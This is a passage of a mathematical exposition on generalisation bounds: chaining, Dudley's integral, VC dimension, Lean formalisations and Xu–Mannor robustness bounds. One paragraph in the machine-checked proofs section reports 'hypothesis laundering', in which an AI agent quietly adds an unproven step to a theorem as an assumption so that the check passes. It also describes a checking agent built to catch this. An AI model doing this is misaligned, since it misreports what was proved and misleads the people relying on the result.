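ρ_S(g, h) = √( (1/n) Σ (g(z_i) − h(z_i))² ),

which never exceeds the supremum distance. Let N_S(G, u) be the covering number of G at radius u in this distance.

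What remains is a bound for finite sets, known as Massart's lemma. If M functions each have root-mean-square size at most a on S, their Rademacher complexity is at most a√(2 ln M / n). For the proof, let X be the largest of the M signed averages and take any λ > 0. The mean of exp(λX) is at most the sum of M means, each at most exp(λ²a²/(2n)), so the expected value of X is at most (ln M)/λ + λa²/(2n). Choosing the best λ gives the lemma. Combined with a cover at radius ε, it yields

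R̂_S(G) ≤ ε + √( 2 ln N_S(G, ε) / n ).

For the threshold classifiers we can take ε = 0 and count n + 1 functions. With n = 10,000 the Rademacher complexity is at most 0.043 and the gap is at most 0.13, whereas the supremum distance gave no bound.

### Chaining through covers at halving radii

This one-radius bound is loose because it treats every centre as if it were far from all the others, although at a small radius most centres have close neighbours. If h and h′ are 0.01 apart, their signed averages typically differ by about 0.01/√n, so once we have controlled h, we need to control only a small correction to reach h′. Chaining controls such corrections at every scale.

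Let r_j = 2^(−j), and let C_j be a smallest cover of G at radius r_j in the distance ρ_S, with N_j centres. All losses lie between 0 and 1, so one centre is enough at radius r₀ = 1. For each g, let π_j(g) be the centre in C_j nearest to g, and write

g = π₀(g) + [π₁(g) − π₀(g)] + … + [π_m(g) − π_(m−1)(g)] + [g − π_m(g)].

The parts contribute to the Rademacher complexity as follows.

- The starting point π₀(g) is the same for every g. Its signed average has mean zero, so it contributes nothing.
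- The j-th link joins two centres at distance at most r_j + r_(j−1) = 3r_j. There are at most N_j × N_(j−1) ≤ N_j² possible links, so by Massart's lemma they contribute at most 6r_j √(ln N_j / n).
- The remainder has size at most r_m and contributes at most r_m.

The sum over links becomes an integral because covering numbers fall as the radius grows. On the interval from r_(j+1) to r_j, which has length r_j/2, the covering number is at least N_j, so r_j √(ln N_j) is at most twice the integral of √(ln N_S(G, u)) over that interval. Stopping the chain at the right m, with r_m below 4ε, gives for every ε between 0 and 1/2

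R̂_S(G) ≤ 4ε + (12/√n) ∫ from ε to 1/2 of √( ln N_S(G, u) ) du.

This is Dudley's entropy integral. Richard Dudley published the original version, for Gaussian processes, in 1967, and later credited Vladimir Sudakov with first stating and proving it. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof with the constants 4 and 12. It allows functions with root-mean-square size up to c, and the integral's upper limit is then c/2.

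The same inequality appears in several forms. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (2010) calls a version with covers on the training points the refined Dudley integral. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) has 4α/√n and 12/n in place of 4ε and 12/√n, but only because its distance omits the division by n. *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019) allows any L^p distance on the sample with p from 2 to infinity. These distances grow with p, so a larger p can only weaken the bound.

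The constant 12 can be reduced to 4√2, about 5.7, by starting at the finest cover and taking π_(j−1)(g) to be the centre nearest to π_j(g), instead of projecting g onto each cover directly. Each link then has length at most 2r_j and is determined by its finer end, so there are only N_j links at level j. The rest of the calculation is the same.

### Two classes worked out

For a class with P parameters, the integral converges even when its lower limit is 0:

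R̂_S(G) ≤ 12 √(P/n) ∫ from 0 to 1/2 of √( ln(Λ/u) ) du.

The integral is 0.63 for Λ = 1 and 1.46 for Λ = 1,000, so the bound on the gap is a constant times √(P/n). The one-radius bound is of order √(P ln n / n), so chaining removes the logarithm of n but not the one of Λ.

Chaining gives no numerical improvement here. With Λ = 1,000, the chained bound on the gap is 35√(P/n), which is 1.1 for P = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, and therefore vacuous. Replacing the constant 12 with 5.7 would reduce it to 0.52, still six times the 0.085 from the one-radius argument. With the constant 12, the chained bound is smaller than the one-radius bound only for n above about 10^2100. The chained bound is useful in theory, for proofs that need the exact order of growth.

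For Lipschitz functions, the integral bound gives a better exponent than a cover at a single radius. Suppose the entropy at radius u is u^(−d), which is the right order for functions with Lipschitz constant 1 on the unit cube. If d > 2, the integral diverges as its lower limit goes to 0, so we need the cut-off ε. The bound is smallest at ε = (9/n)^(1/d), where it equals 4ε·d/(d − 2). The rate is therefore n^(−1/d), compared with n^(−1/(d+2)) for a single radius. For d = 1 the integral converges and the rate is 1/√n, and for d = 2 the rate is (ln n)/√n.

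The true rate for this class is n^(−1/d). Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed on [0,1]^d, and let g(x) be the distance from x to the nearest training input in the maximum norm. This function has Lipschitz constant 1 and training loss 0. A ball of radius t has volume at most (2t)^d, so at most a fraction n(2t)^d of the cube lies within t of a training input. The expected loss of g is therefore at least n^(−1/d)/2 × d/(d + 1) for every training set. Any bound that holds uniformly over the class must be at least this large.

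The table gives the two rates, without their constants, and this unavoidable gap for n = 1.28 million, the size of the usual ImageNet training set.

| d | One radius, n^(−1/(d+2)) | Chaining, n^(−1/d) | Unavoidable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 784 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

For d = 20 the rate is about 0.5, and halving it would take 2^20 (about a million) times as much data. With constants included, the chained bound on the gap is about 4.9, which is vacuous. Real images are not uniform on a cube, and if they lie on a set of lower intrinsic dimension, that dimension replaces d in the exponent.

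Published bounds can be even looser. *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (2014) applies the integral to Lipschitz classifiers with k classes, but simplifies a logarithmic factor in the entropy and gets the exponent 1/(d + 1). Its cut-off falls below 1 only when n exceeds 9(16L)^d ln(5k), where L is the Lipschitz constant. For L = 1 and d = 20, this is more than 10^25 examples.

### VC dimension and fat-shattering dimension

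Classes of two-label classifiers have a simpler measure of size, the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension k is the size of the largest set it shatters. Threshold classifiers have k = 1. Intervals, which predict 1 between two endpoints, have k = 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. Half-spaces in d dimensions have k = d + 1. In these examples k equals the number of free parameters, but the family sgn(sin(tx)) has one parameter, t, and infinite VC dimension.

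The link to covering numbers is the Sauer–Shelah lemma. On n ≥ k points, a class of VC dimension k produces at most (en/k)^k different labellings. The metric entropy on the training set, at every radius, is therefore at most k ln(en/k). Petersen and Zech state the resulting bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

gap(f) ≤ √( 2k ln(en/k) / n ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The first term is below 1 only when there are more than about 5.4 examples per unit of the VC dimension k. For fixed-depth networks with P parameters and ReLU units, which output the larger of 0 and their input, Petersen and Zech cite an upper bound on k of order P ln P. With this bound, the guarantee needs many more examples than parameters.

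They also derive a lower bound. For every class of VC dimension k and every n, there is a distribution for which, with probability at least 1/64, the training and expected error of some function in the class differ by more than √(k/(1280n)). Apart from constants, the upper and lower bounds differ only by the logarithm. Chaining removes the logarithm by using a 1995 theorem of Haussler, which bounds the covering number at radius u by order k(C/u)^(2k) for a constant C, however many points there are. The class behaves like one with 2k parameters, and the chaining integral gives a bound of order √(k/n) on the gap.

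Shattering by real-valued functions needs a notion of scale. A class shatters n points at width γ if there are levels t₁, …, tₙ such that, for every choice of "above" or "below" at each point, some function in the class is at least γ from t_i on the chosen side at every point i. The fat-shattering dimension at width γ is the largest number of points the class shatters at that width. If the class shatters the whole training set, then for any signs σ some function is at least γ above t_i wherever σ_i = +1 and at least γ below it elsewhere, so the Rademacher complexity is at least γ.

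The fat-shattering dimension and the metric entropy bound each other. If the class shatters k points at width γ, we can choose at least e^(k/8) of the 2^k patterns so that any two differ on more than a quarter of the points. The corresponding functions are more than γ apart in root-mean-square distance, so the entropy on those points at radius γ/2 is at least k/8. In the other direction, Mendelson and Vershynin proved in 2003 that the entropy at radius u is at most a constant times ln(2/u) times the fat-shattering dimension at a width proportional to u.

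For functions with values in [0, 1] and Lipschitz constant at most L, the fat-shattering dimension at width γ ≤ 1/2 is the largest number of inputs that are pairwise at least 2γ/L apart. If two points are closer than that, no choice of levels lets the class put either point at least γ above its level while the other is at least γ below its own. If all the points are at least that far apart, the class can take the values 1/2 + γ and 1/2 − γ on them in any pattern. Finding the largest shattered set is therefore the same as packing the input space, which is why d appears in the exponent of the rate.

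### When the integral is tight

We can bound how much the integral overestimates by first replacing the random signs with independent standard Gaussian variables, which turns the expected supremum of the averages into the Gaussian complexity. Sudakov's lower bound is that the Gaussian complexity is at least c·u√(ln N_S(G, u) / n) for some universal constant c and every radius u. Dudley's upper bound adds up quantities of this form over all halving radii, while Sudakov's takes only the largest. For n = 1.28 million there are about ten halvings between radius 1 and radius 1/√n, so the integral is too large by a factor of at most about ten, apart from constants.

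The two bounds agree when one scale dominates the sum. The coarsest scale dominates for classes with P parameters, and the finest dominates for Lipschitz functions with d > 2. The bounds differ most when the entropy grows like 1/u², because every scale then contributes equally. For Lipschitz functions in the plane, the standard example, the integral gives the rate (ln n)/√n, but a 1984 theorem of Ajtai, Komlós and Tusnády implies that the correct order is √(ln n)/√n.

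Symmetry also makes the integral tight. *Simple and Sharp Generalization Bounds via Lifting* (Liu, 2025) uses a theorem of Fernique about stationary Gaussian processes, in which, for any two members of the class, some distance-preserving symmetry maps one to the other. For these processes, the integral is at most a constant times the expected supremum, and a published estimate of that constant is 432. Without symmetry, the class may be more crowded in some parts than in others, and the covering number reflects the crowded parts even when the largest values occur elsewhere.

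Generic chaining, developed by Michel Talagrand, corrects for this. Let μ be a way of spreading a total weight of 1 over the class, and let μ(B(g, u)) be the weight that lies within distance u of g. Talagrand's majorizing measure theorem says that the expected supremum of a Gaussian process equals, up to universal constants,

inf over μ, sup over g, of ∫ √( ln( 1 / μ(B(g, u)) ) ) du.

The weights work like the unequal shares of the failure probability δ that compression bounds give to different models, but they apply at every scale. Zadik (2026), in *A Bayesian Proof and Interpretation of Talagrand's Majorizing Measure Theorem*, gives a short proof of the lower bound, the harder half of the theorem. He considers recovering a hidden member of the class from a noisy observation, and shows that the expected supremum is half the squared error of the maximum-likelihood estimate, added up over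 all signal strengths. No estimate can have a smaller error than the Bayes-optimal one, whose total error, for a suitable prior, is at least a constant times Talagrand's quantity.

Good weights for a concrete class are often hard to find, as Liu notes, so most generalisation bounds still use Dudley's integral. Liu replaces the weights with a quantity from information theory and applies the method to estimating an unknown mean in an ellipsoid with axis lengths i^(−β). Dudley's integral and the new method give the same rate in n, but as β approaches 1/2 the coefficient grows like 1/(2β − 1) with the integral and at most like 1/√(2β − 1) with the new method. At β = 0.505 these expressions equal 100 and 10. Older methods can also reach the smaller coefficient, so the example is better evidence against applying the integral directly than for any particular replacement.

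Unlike a Gaussian average, an average with random signs can never exceed the mean absolute value of the function, so a function with a large spike on one training point matters less than Gaussian theory suggests. Bednorz and Latała proved in 2014 that this effect and generic chaining together determine the supremum up to constants, a result now called the Bernoulli theorem. *A Bayesian Proof of the Bernoulli Theorem* (Liu and Zadik, 2026) extends the Bayesian proof to this result, and Liu reports that an internal OpenAI model found another short proof.

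### Machine-checked proofs

Several groups have written these arguments in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. An earlier project in another system, by Bagnall and Stewart in 2019, covered only finite classes. Sonoda and colleagues formalised the full argument for infinite classes, from symmetrisation and McDiarmid's inequality to Dudley's integral. For functions with values between −b and b, their main theorem bounds the largest absolute difference between average and mean by 2R + b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), where R is the expected Rademacher complexity, defined with absolute values around the signed averages. The work took more than two years and was mostly manual.

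Sonoda and colleagues put much of their effort into measurability, a condition that textbooks tend to pass over. Probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable events, and the event that *some* function in an uncountable class has a large gap need not be measurable. They first prove the theorem for countable classes. They then extend it to classes whose parameter space has a countable dense subset and is first-countable (a mild topological condition), assuming that the functions are uniformly bounded and vary continuously with the parameter. The extension does not cover the zero-one loss of a neural network, which jumps as the weights change. A network with floating-point weights belongs to a finite class, for which the measurability problem does not arise.

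For classifiers with two labels, Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, gives a weaker sufficient condition for symmetrisation. Earlier work by Krapp and Wirth required the largest gap between the two samples to be Borel measurable. Gupta shows that symmetrisation needs only an event that differs from a Borel set by a set of probability zero. This holds whenever the prediction is a measurable function of the parameters and the input together, as it is for ordinary networks, and the correct labels are a measurable function of the input. Gupta also constructs a class that meets only the weaker condition, consisting of the zero function and the indicators of single points a, where a ranges over a set that is analytic but not Borel. The main results are checked in Lean.

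The largest of these projects is Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, with about 30,000 lines of Lean. Its version of Dudley's theorem applies to sub-Gaussian processes, where the difference between the values at two points has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ times the distance between the points. Signed averages are the case σ = 1/√n. The constant is 12√2, about 17, and the integral starts at 0. The proof bounds the supremum over finite nets, then extends the bound to a countable dense set by taking a limit and to the whole set by continuity of the process.

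The formal statement lists conditions that usually go unmentioned, such as a finite entropy integral, continuous sample paths and integrable exponentials of the differences. The integrability conditions matter because Lean defines the integral of a non-integrable function to be 0, so a bound on such an integral would not constrain the supremum. Zhang and colleagues then apply the theorem to linear regression with n observations, noise level σ and a data matrix of rank r. They restrict the class to functions near the true one (localisation) and cover a ball in r dimensions. The resulting squared prediction error is at most a constant times σ²r/n, without the logarithm that covering at a single radius would leave.

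Zhang and colleagues designed the proofs, and an AI agent, Claude Code, wrote most of the Lean code during about 500 hours of supervised work. Three of the target statements were false. One used rectangles to bound an integral from above although the integrand was not monotone, an easy mistake when replacing the sum over links with an integral. The agent failed to prove these statements and kept proposing larger rewrites until people found the errors with explicit counterexamples.

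A proof can also pass the checker while establishing less than intended. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, describe how an AI agent that cannot prove a step may add it to the theorem as an assumption, which they call hypothesis laundering. In their system, a separate agent compares every assumption with the source textbook and flags any that the book does not support. In a generalisation bound, an extra assumption about the function class could exclude the networks for which someone wants the guarantee.

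Later projects can build on the covering arguments in *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025), which formalises covering and packing numbers, the inequalities that relate them to each other and to volumes, and a chaining argument written for reuse.

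## Covering the input space: the robustness bound

Covering the data instead of the function class gives a bound with a term specific to the trained model. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, start from the observation that a model should do about as well on new examples as on the training set if its loss hardly changes between a training example and its neighbours.

### Definition and proof

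Before the data arrive, divide the space of labelled examples z = (x, y) into K cells. Train a model on S, and let v(S) be the largest difference between its loss at a training example and its loss at any other point of the same cell. Xu and Mannor then call the training procedure (K, v(S))-robust. If the loss lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ

gap(f) ≤ v(S) + B √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n ).

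For the proof, let p_i be the probability that a new example falls in cell i, n_i the number of training examples in that cell, and a_i the expected loss of the trained model on a new example from it. The expected loss is Σ p_i a_i, so

gap(f) = Σ (p_i − n_i/n) a_i + [ Σ (n_i/n) a_i − L_S(f) ].

The bracket is an average over the training examples. Each example contributes the mean loss of its cell minus its own loss, which is at most v(S). The first sum is at most B Σ |p_i − n_i/n|, so we only need to show that the cell counts are close to their expected values.

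Let A be the union of all cells that received fewer examples than expected. The p_i and the n_i/n both sum to 1, so the shortfall in A equals the surplus elsewhere, and Σ |p_i − n_i/n| is twice the shortfall in A. For any one union of cells, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a shortfall of t/2 or more to exp(−nt²/2). There are 2^K unions, so the union bound gives

Pr[ Σ |p_i − n_i/n| ≥ t ] ≤ 2^K exp(−nt²/2),

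a result known as the Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality. Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for t completes the proof.

The random event in this proof concerns only the counts, and the trained model enters afterwards through a_i and v(S), so the model may depend on the data in any way. The argument also makes the second term twice as large as necessary. Since every a_i lies between 0 and B, the first sum is at most B times the shortfall in A, which equals (B/2) Σ |p_i − n_i/n|. The second term then becomes B √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)). For B = 1 this is exactly the union bound for a list of 2^K models. The figures below keep Xu and Mannor's constant unless stated otherwise.

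The partition must not depend on the training set. Otherwise we could put the n training examples in one cell and everything else in another. The memoriser, which is right on the training inputs and wrong everywhere else, would then have v(S) = 0 with K = 2. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound would be 0.03, although the true gap is 1. With a partition into ordinary regions, v(S) is 1 for the memoriser, so the bound is vacuous.

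One can, however, fix a sequence of partitions before training, one for each K, and choose among them afterwards. Xu and Mannor give the partition with K cells a share δ/(K(K+1)) of the failure probability, and these shares sum to δ. For K = 100,000 this adds 46 to the 138,629 already in the numerator. Their paper leaves open the case of partitions that adapt to the training set, which nearest-neighbour methods would need.

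### Lipschitz losses

The simplest robust procedure predicts the most common training label in each cell of the input space. Its prediction is constant on every cell, so with two labels it has v(S) = 0 and K equal to twice the number of input cells.

For other models, v(S) usually comes from a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the loss of the trained model is c-Lipschitz in the example z. Build the cells from a smallest cover of the example space at radius r/2, as in the count of Lipschitz functions. Two examples in the same cell are at most r apart, so their losses differ by at most c·r. The procedure is therefore robust with

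K = N(r/2) and v(S) = c·r

for every r > 0. The constant c may depend on the training set.

In some methods the training objective limits c. The Lasso fits a linear predictor w·x by minimising the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. This objective is no larger at the solution than at w = 0, so the solution's absolute weights sum to at most (mean of y²)/λ. The absolute error |y − w·x| then has Lipschitz constant at most 1 + (mean of y²)/λ in the maximum norm. With labels between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.1, this is at most 11. Xu and Mannor treat support vector machines in the same way.

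Their example network has D layers. The activation function has Lipschitz constant at most β, and the absolute weights entering each unit sum to at most α. Each layer stretches maximum-norm distances by at most αβ, so the absolute error has Lipschitz constant at most 1 + (αβ)^D. The 1 comes from the label; the example omits it, but the underlying lemma includes it. The bound does not depend on the number of units per layer.

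Depth matters when αβ is above 1. For ten ReLU layers with α = 2, the constant is 1,025. Suppose such a network has a single input, the input and label are both between 0 and 1, and the loss is at most 1. Cells of side s then give a bound of about 1,025s + √(2 ln 2 / (s²n)), and bringing this below 1 takes at least 23 million examples, whatever the value of s.

### Choosing the radius

Smaller cells reduce v(S) but increase K. The table shows this trade-off for examples that fill a unit cube under the maximum norm, where the cube's five dimensions include the label, with c = 1, B = 1, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05.

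| Cells per side | K | v(S) | Term from the counts | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,200,000 | 0.05 | 2.11 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

If c is 10 instead, the best grid still has 10 cells per side, and the bound is 1.37. In d dimensions the two terms balance when r is of order (c²n)^(−1/(d+2)), and the bound is then of order c^(d/(d+2)) · n^(−1/(d+2)).

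Even with v(S) = 0, the bound is below 1 only if 2K ln 2 < n. Cells of side 0.1 give K = 10^d, so with a million examples the count term is 0.37 for d = 5 and 1.18 for d = 6. Each extra dimension requires ten times as much data to keep the term the same size. The sharper constant lowers the figure for d = 6 to 0.59, which is still worse than guessing between two equally common classes. The coarsest grid, with two cells per side, keeps the count term below 1 for up to 19 dimensions, but then v(S) is c/2. For the 784 pixels of MNIST, that grid has 2^784, or about 10^236, cells.

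### Margins in input space

The zero-one loss has no Lipschitz constant, because it jumps at the boundary between classes. Robustness can still hold, with v(S) = 0, if the training examples are far enough from that boundary. The input margin of a training example is the radius of the largest ball around it in which the classifier predicts the example's label everywhere. If every training example has an input margin above γ, we can cover the inputs at radius γ/2 and give each class its own copy of the cells. Any point in the same cell as a training example has the same label and lies within γ of it, so the classifier is right on both. With q classes, this gives K = q·N(γ/2) cells.

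The cell size is now a property of the classifier, and K follows from the geometry of the data. Sokolić and colleagues insert the covering number (C/r)^k of a k-dimensional manifold and obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap(f) ≤ √( 2 ln 2 · q · (2C/γ)^k / n ) + √( 2 ln(1/δ) / n ).

For ten classes, k = 10, C = 1 and 60,000 examples, roughly as in MNIST, an input margin of 1 gives K = 10,240 and a first term of 0.49. Halving the margin multiplies that term by 2^(k/2) = 32, to 15.6. A margin of 1 is demanding here, because C = 1 means that a single ball of radius 1 contains all the data, and training examples of different classes would have to be farther apart than that radius.

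Input margins are hard to measure directly, but the network's derivatives bound them from below. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the class scores with respect to the inputs, and its spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small step. Let m be the margin of a training example, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class, and let J be the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian near the example. A step of length s changes the difference between two scores by at most √2·J·s, so the input margin is at least m/(√2·J).

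Sokolić and colleagues give the radius as √2·m/J, which is twice m/(√2·J) and cannot be right in general. For example, a classifier that gives a positive number x the scores x and −x has m = 2x and J = √2. Its decision boundary is at distance x, but their formula gives 2x. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius reduces the number of cells by a factor of about 1,000.

Their main conclusion still holds after the correction. For the usual activation functions, J is at most the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices. If that product stays bounded, the bound does not grow with the depth or width of the network, whereas earlier bounds of this kind grew exponentially with depth. They note that the more common Frobenius norm, the root of the sum of squared weights, gives a much looser bound. A square matrix with M orthonormal rows has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm √M, so for ten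 such layers with M = 100, the product of the spectral norms is 1 and the product of the Frobenius norms is 10^10.

Keeping J small while fitting the data may require a large network. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that a classifier with too few parameters for its sample size and input dimension can fit the training data only with a large Lipschitz constant or low confidence. Either makes the guaranteed input margin small.

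### Symmetry

The label often stays the same under certain transformations of the input, such as shifts of an image. Suppose every input comes from applying one of T transformations to a point in a smaller base set X₀, and the classifier gives the same scores to all transformed versions of a point. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers*, observe that a cell can then contain a region of X₀ together with all its transformed copies. This replaces N(X, γ/2) with N(X₀, γ/2) in the margin bound.

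The covering number falls by a factor of at least T, and so the bound falls by a factor of at least √T, under two conditions. First, different transformations must send any two base points more than γ apart, so that a ball of radius γ/2 can touch only one of the T copies of X₀. Second, no transformation may bring base points closer together, so that each copy needs at least as many balls as X₀ itself.

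The illustration uses four shapes (a cross, a circle, a corner and a curve) in images of 16 × 16 pixels, with all 256 cyclic shifts. Both conditions hold for γ below 0.75, and the bound shrinks by a factor of 16. With cells of side 0.1, dividing K by 256 has the same effect as removing about 2.4 dimensions. Rotating the circle and the cross by 90 degrees gives the same images, so invariance to those rotations gives no reduction.

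The theorem compares upper bounds, so it does not prove that the generalisation gaps themselves differ by a factor of √T. To test whether they do, Sokolić and colleagues trained ordinary and rotation-invariant convolutional networks on MNIST digits rotated by random multiples of 180, 90 or 45 degrees, so that T was 2, 4 or 8. The ratio of the two gaps roughly followed √T, but was larger than predicted for small training sets and smaller for large ones. Sokolić and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary network learns part of the invariance when it has enough data.

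### Exceptions and dependent data

The definition of v(S) takes a maximum over all training examples, so a single example close to the class boundary can ruin it. Xu and Mannor therefore define pseudo-robustness, in which the condition holds for only n̂ of the n training examples. The bound becomes

gap(f) ≤ (n̂/n) v(S) + B (n − n̂)/n + B √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n ).

Each exception counts as if its loss were wrong by the full B. If 2% of the training examples lie within γ of the boundary, the margin bound rises by 0.02. The relaxed version also helps with unbounded data, which have no finite cover. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) uses the neural-network example on a bounded region and counts the training examples outside that region as exceptions.

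Xu and Mannor show that controlling the cell counts bounds the mean loss and also keeps each quantile of the loss on new data close to the training quantiles. For the grid with 3,125 cells in the table above, the 90th percentile on new data lies between the 83rd and 97th percentiles on the training set, up to an error of v(S).

The robustness bound extends to examples from a Markov chain, where each example depends on the previous one. The proof gives a rate of n^(−1/4), but the concentration inequality it cites would give the usual n^(−1/2) if the proof did not square the deviation.

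*Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (Vasileiou, Stoll and Morris, 2025) treats another kind of dependence, between nodes of the same graph. Examples from different graphs are independent, and at most D training examples come from any one graph. The bound then has n/D in place of the number of examples n, and a slightly larger K. Each cell contains nodes whose surroundings are similar under a distance for which graph neural networks are Lipschitz.

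In their experiment on the PATTERN benchmark, models trained on 120,000 nodes had a gap between test and training loss of 0.62 when the nodes came from about 1,000 graphs and 0.10 when they came from about 11,000. On the CLUSTER benchmark, the gap fell from 1.55 to 0.06, but this is weaker evidence because the models trained on more graphs hardly fitted their training data. Their training loss was 1.57, compared with 0.25 for the models trained on fewer graphs.

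### Is robustness necessary?

A model can generalise without being robust in the cell-based sense. A classifier that errs only on a set of probability one in a million has a gap of at most one in a million, but if every cell contains part of that set, v(S) = 1. Neural networks resemble this classifier to the extent that they have adversarial examples, inputs that a tiny deliberate change causes them to misclassify. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) cites such examples as a reason why the robustness assumption often fails in practice.

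Xu and Mannor prove that a procedure generalises if and only if it is weakly robust, a weaker property than robustness. Generalising here means that the procedure's gap is at most an amount that tends to 0 as the training set size n grows. The procedure is weakly robust if there are sets D_n of possible samples of size n such that a fresh sample falls in D_n with probability tending to 1, and the trained model's average loss on the worst sample in D_n exceeds its training loss by at most an amount that tends to 0.

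If the model does well on every sample in D_n, then it does well on almost all fresh samples, so its expected loss, which is the mean over fresh samples, is also low. Conversely, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the trained model on a fresh sample, because the model does not depend on that sample. On almost all fresh samples, the average loss is therefore close to the expected loss, and D_n can be the set of those samples.

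The second half of the proof also shows that the equivalence has little practical use. The sets D_n depend on the trained model and on the unknown distribution, and checking that they exist amounts to checking that the model generalises. The theorem involves no cells or covering numbers, and it gives no rate and no numerical bound for a finite training set. It does show that any procedure that generalises must be insensitive to the sample in some sense.

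### Comparison with uniform convergence

For a Lipschitz loss, the robustness bound is almost the same formula as the one-radius uniform bound. Let G be the class of losses with values in [0, 1] and Lipschitz constant at most L. Its metric entropy at radius ε is at most N(ε/(2L)) ln⌈1/ε⌉. Writing ε = c·r in the robustness bound, with the sharper constant, gives

- uniform convergence: 2ε + √( (N(ε/(2L)) ln⌈1/ε⌉ + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )
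- robustness: ε + √( (N(ε/(2c)) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Both bounds use the same covering number, evaluated at L in the first and at c in the second. L must hold for every function in a class fixed in advance, while c is specific to the trained model.

Uniform convergence can also give a bound that depends on the trained model's own constant L, up to a factor of two, so the robustness bound's advantage is smaller than it looks. To get such a bound, we apply the uniform bound to the classes with L = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, give each a share of the failure probability, and use the smallest class that contains the trained model. The robustness proof controls only the cell counts, and whenever that control holds, the inequality holds for every model at once, each with its own v(S).

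The more important difference is that v(S) is local. A model can be arbitrarily steep in cells without training examples, or have an infinite Lipschitz constant, as classifiers with the zero-one loss do, and still have a small v(S). However, v(S) depends on the loss at unsampled points. Than and Phan note that robustness bounds cannot be computed exactly from the training set alone and are typically vacuous for modern networks.

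No proof can remove the dimension from the rate of a bound that uses only c and the covering number. The distance to the nearest training input, used above to show that the rate n^(−1/d) is unavoidable, is a counterexample here too because it has c = 1. The robustness bound has the slower rate n^(−1/(d+2)), as does the uniform bound at one radius.

Restricting the form of the model can reduce the number of balls needed. *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees* (2025) applies von Luxburg and Bousquet's 2004 version of the count of Lipschitz functions only to functions of a single variable, for which the number of balls needed to cover the inputs grows like 1/r.

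Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, instead build the insensitivity into the classifier by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each input before classifying it. For any network, moving the input by a Euclidean distance of at most r then changes the probability of any set of labels by at most 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With σ = 4r, the bound is 0.10.

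The class of all classifiers whose label probabilities change by at most ε over a distance r has Rademacher complexity at most √(Nq/n) + ε, where q is the number of classes and N is the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the n training inputs. N never exceeds n, even where covering the whole input space takes 10^784 balls. But if no ball of radius r contains two training inputs, N equals n and the bound is vacuous. The bound is therefore useful only if the training inputs cluster at the radius over which the classifier is stable.

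## Counting only the cells that contain data

The counting term of the robustness bound grows like √K, where K is the number of cells in the partition, including those that data never fall in. For MNIST, nearly all of the 10^784 cells of side 0.1 are empty. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2022) replaced √K with √(T ln K), where T is the number of cells that contain at least one training example.

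### Why √K seemed unavoidable

The √K comes from the sum Σ |p_i − n_i/n|, the total difference between each cell's probability and its share of the training set. If all K cells have probability 1/K and n is much larger than K, each count n_i typically differs from its mean by about √(n/K). Each term of the sum is then about 1/√(Kn), and the K terms add up to about √(K/n). An inequality that holds for every distribution can therefore improve on this by at most a constant factor. Kawaguchi and colleagues credit the formal lower bound to a 2020 paper by Qian and colleagues. That paper also refuted an improvement that Agrawal and Jia had announced in 2017, and they accepted the correction.

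However, this kind of lower bound concerns only the worst distribution, which here spreads the data evenly over the cells. In general, the deviation of cell i is about √(p_i/n), and the sum of the deviations is about Σ√p_i / √n. With 1,000 equal cells, Σ√p_i is √1000 = 31.6. If one cell has probability 0.999 and the others share the rest equally, Σ√p_i is only 2.0. The probabilities p_i are unknown, so a usable bound has to replace Σ√p_i with a quantity that we can compute from the training set.

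### The probability of the empty cells

The proof starts by controlling each cell separately. With probability at least 1 − δ, every cell satisfies

p_i − n_i/n ≤ √( 2 p_i ln(2K/δ) / n )

n_i/n − p_i ≤ √( p_i ln(2K/δ) / n ),

except that in cells with very small p_i the second limit is 2 ln(2K/δ)/n. Only ln K appears because the union bound runs over K cells, whereas Xu and Mannor's proof takes it over all 2^K unions of cells.

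We sum the first inequality over the T occupied cells. Their p_i sum to at most 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their √p_i sum to at most √T. The occupied cells therefore contribute at most √(2T ln(2K/δ)/n).

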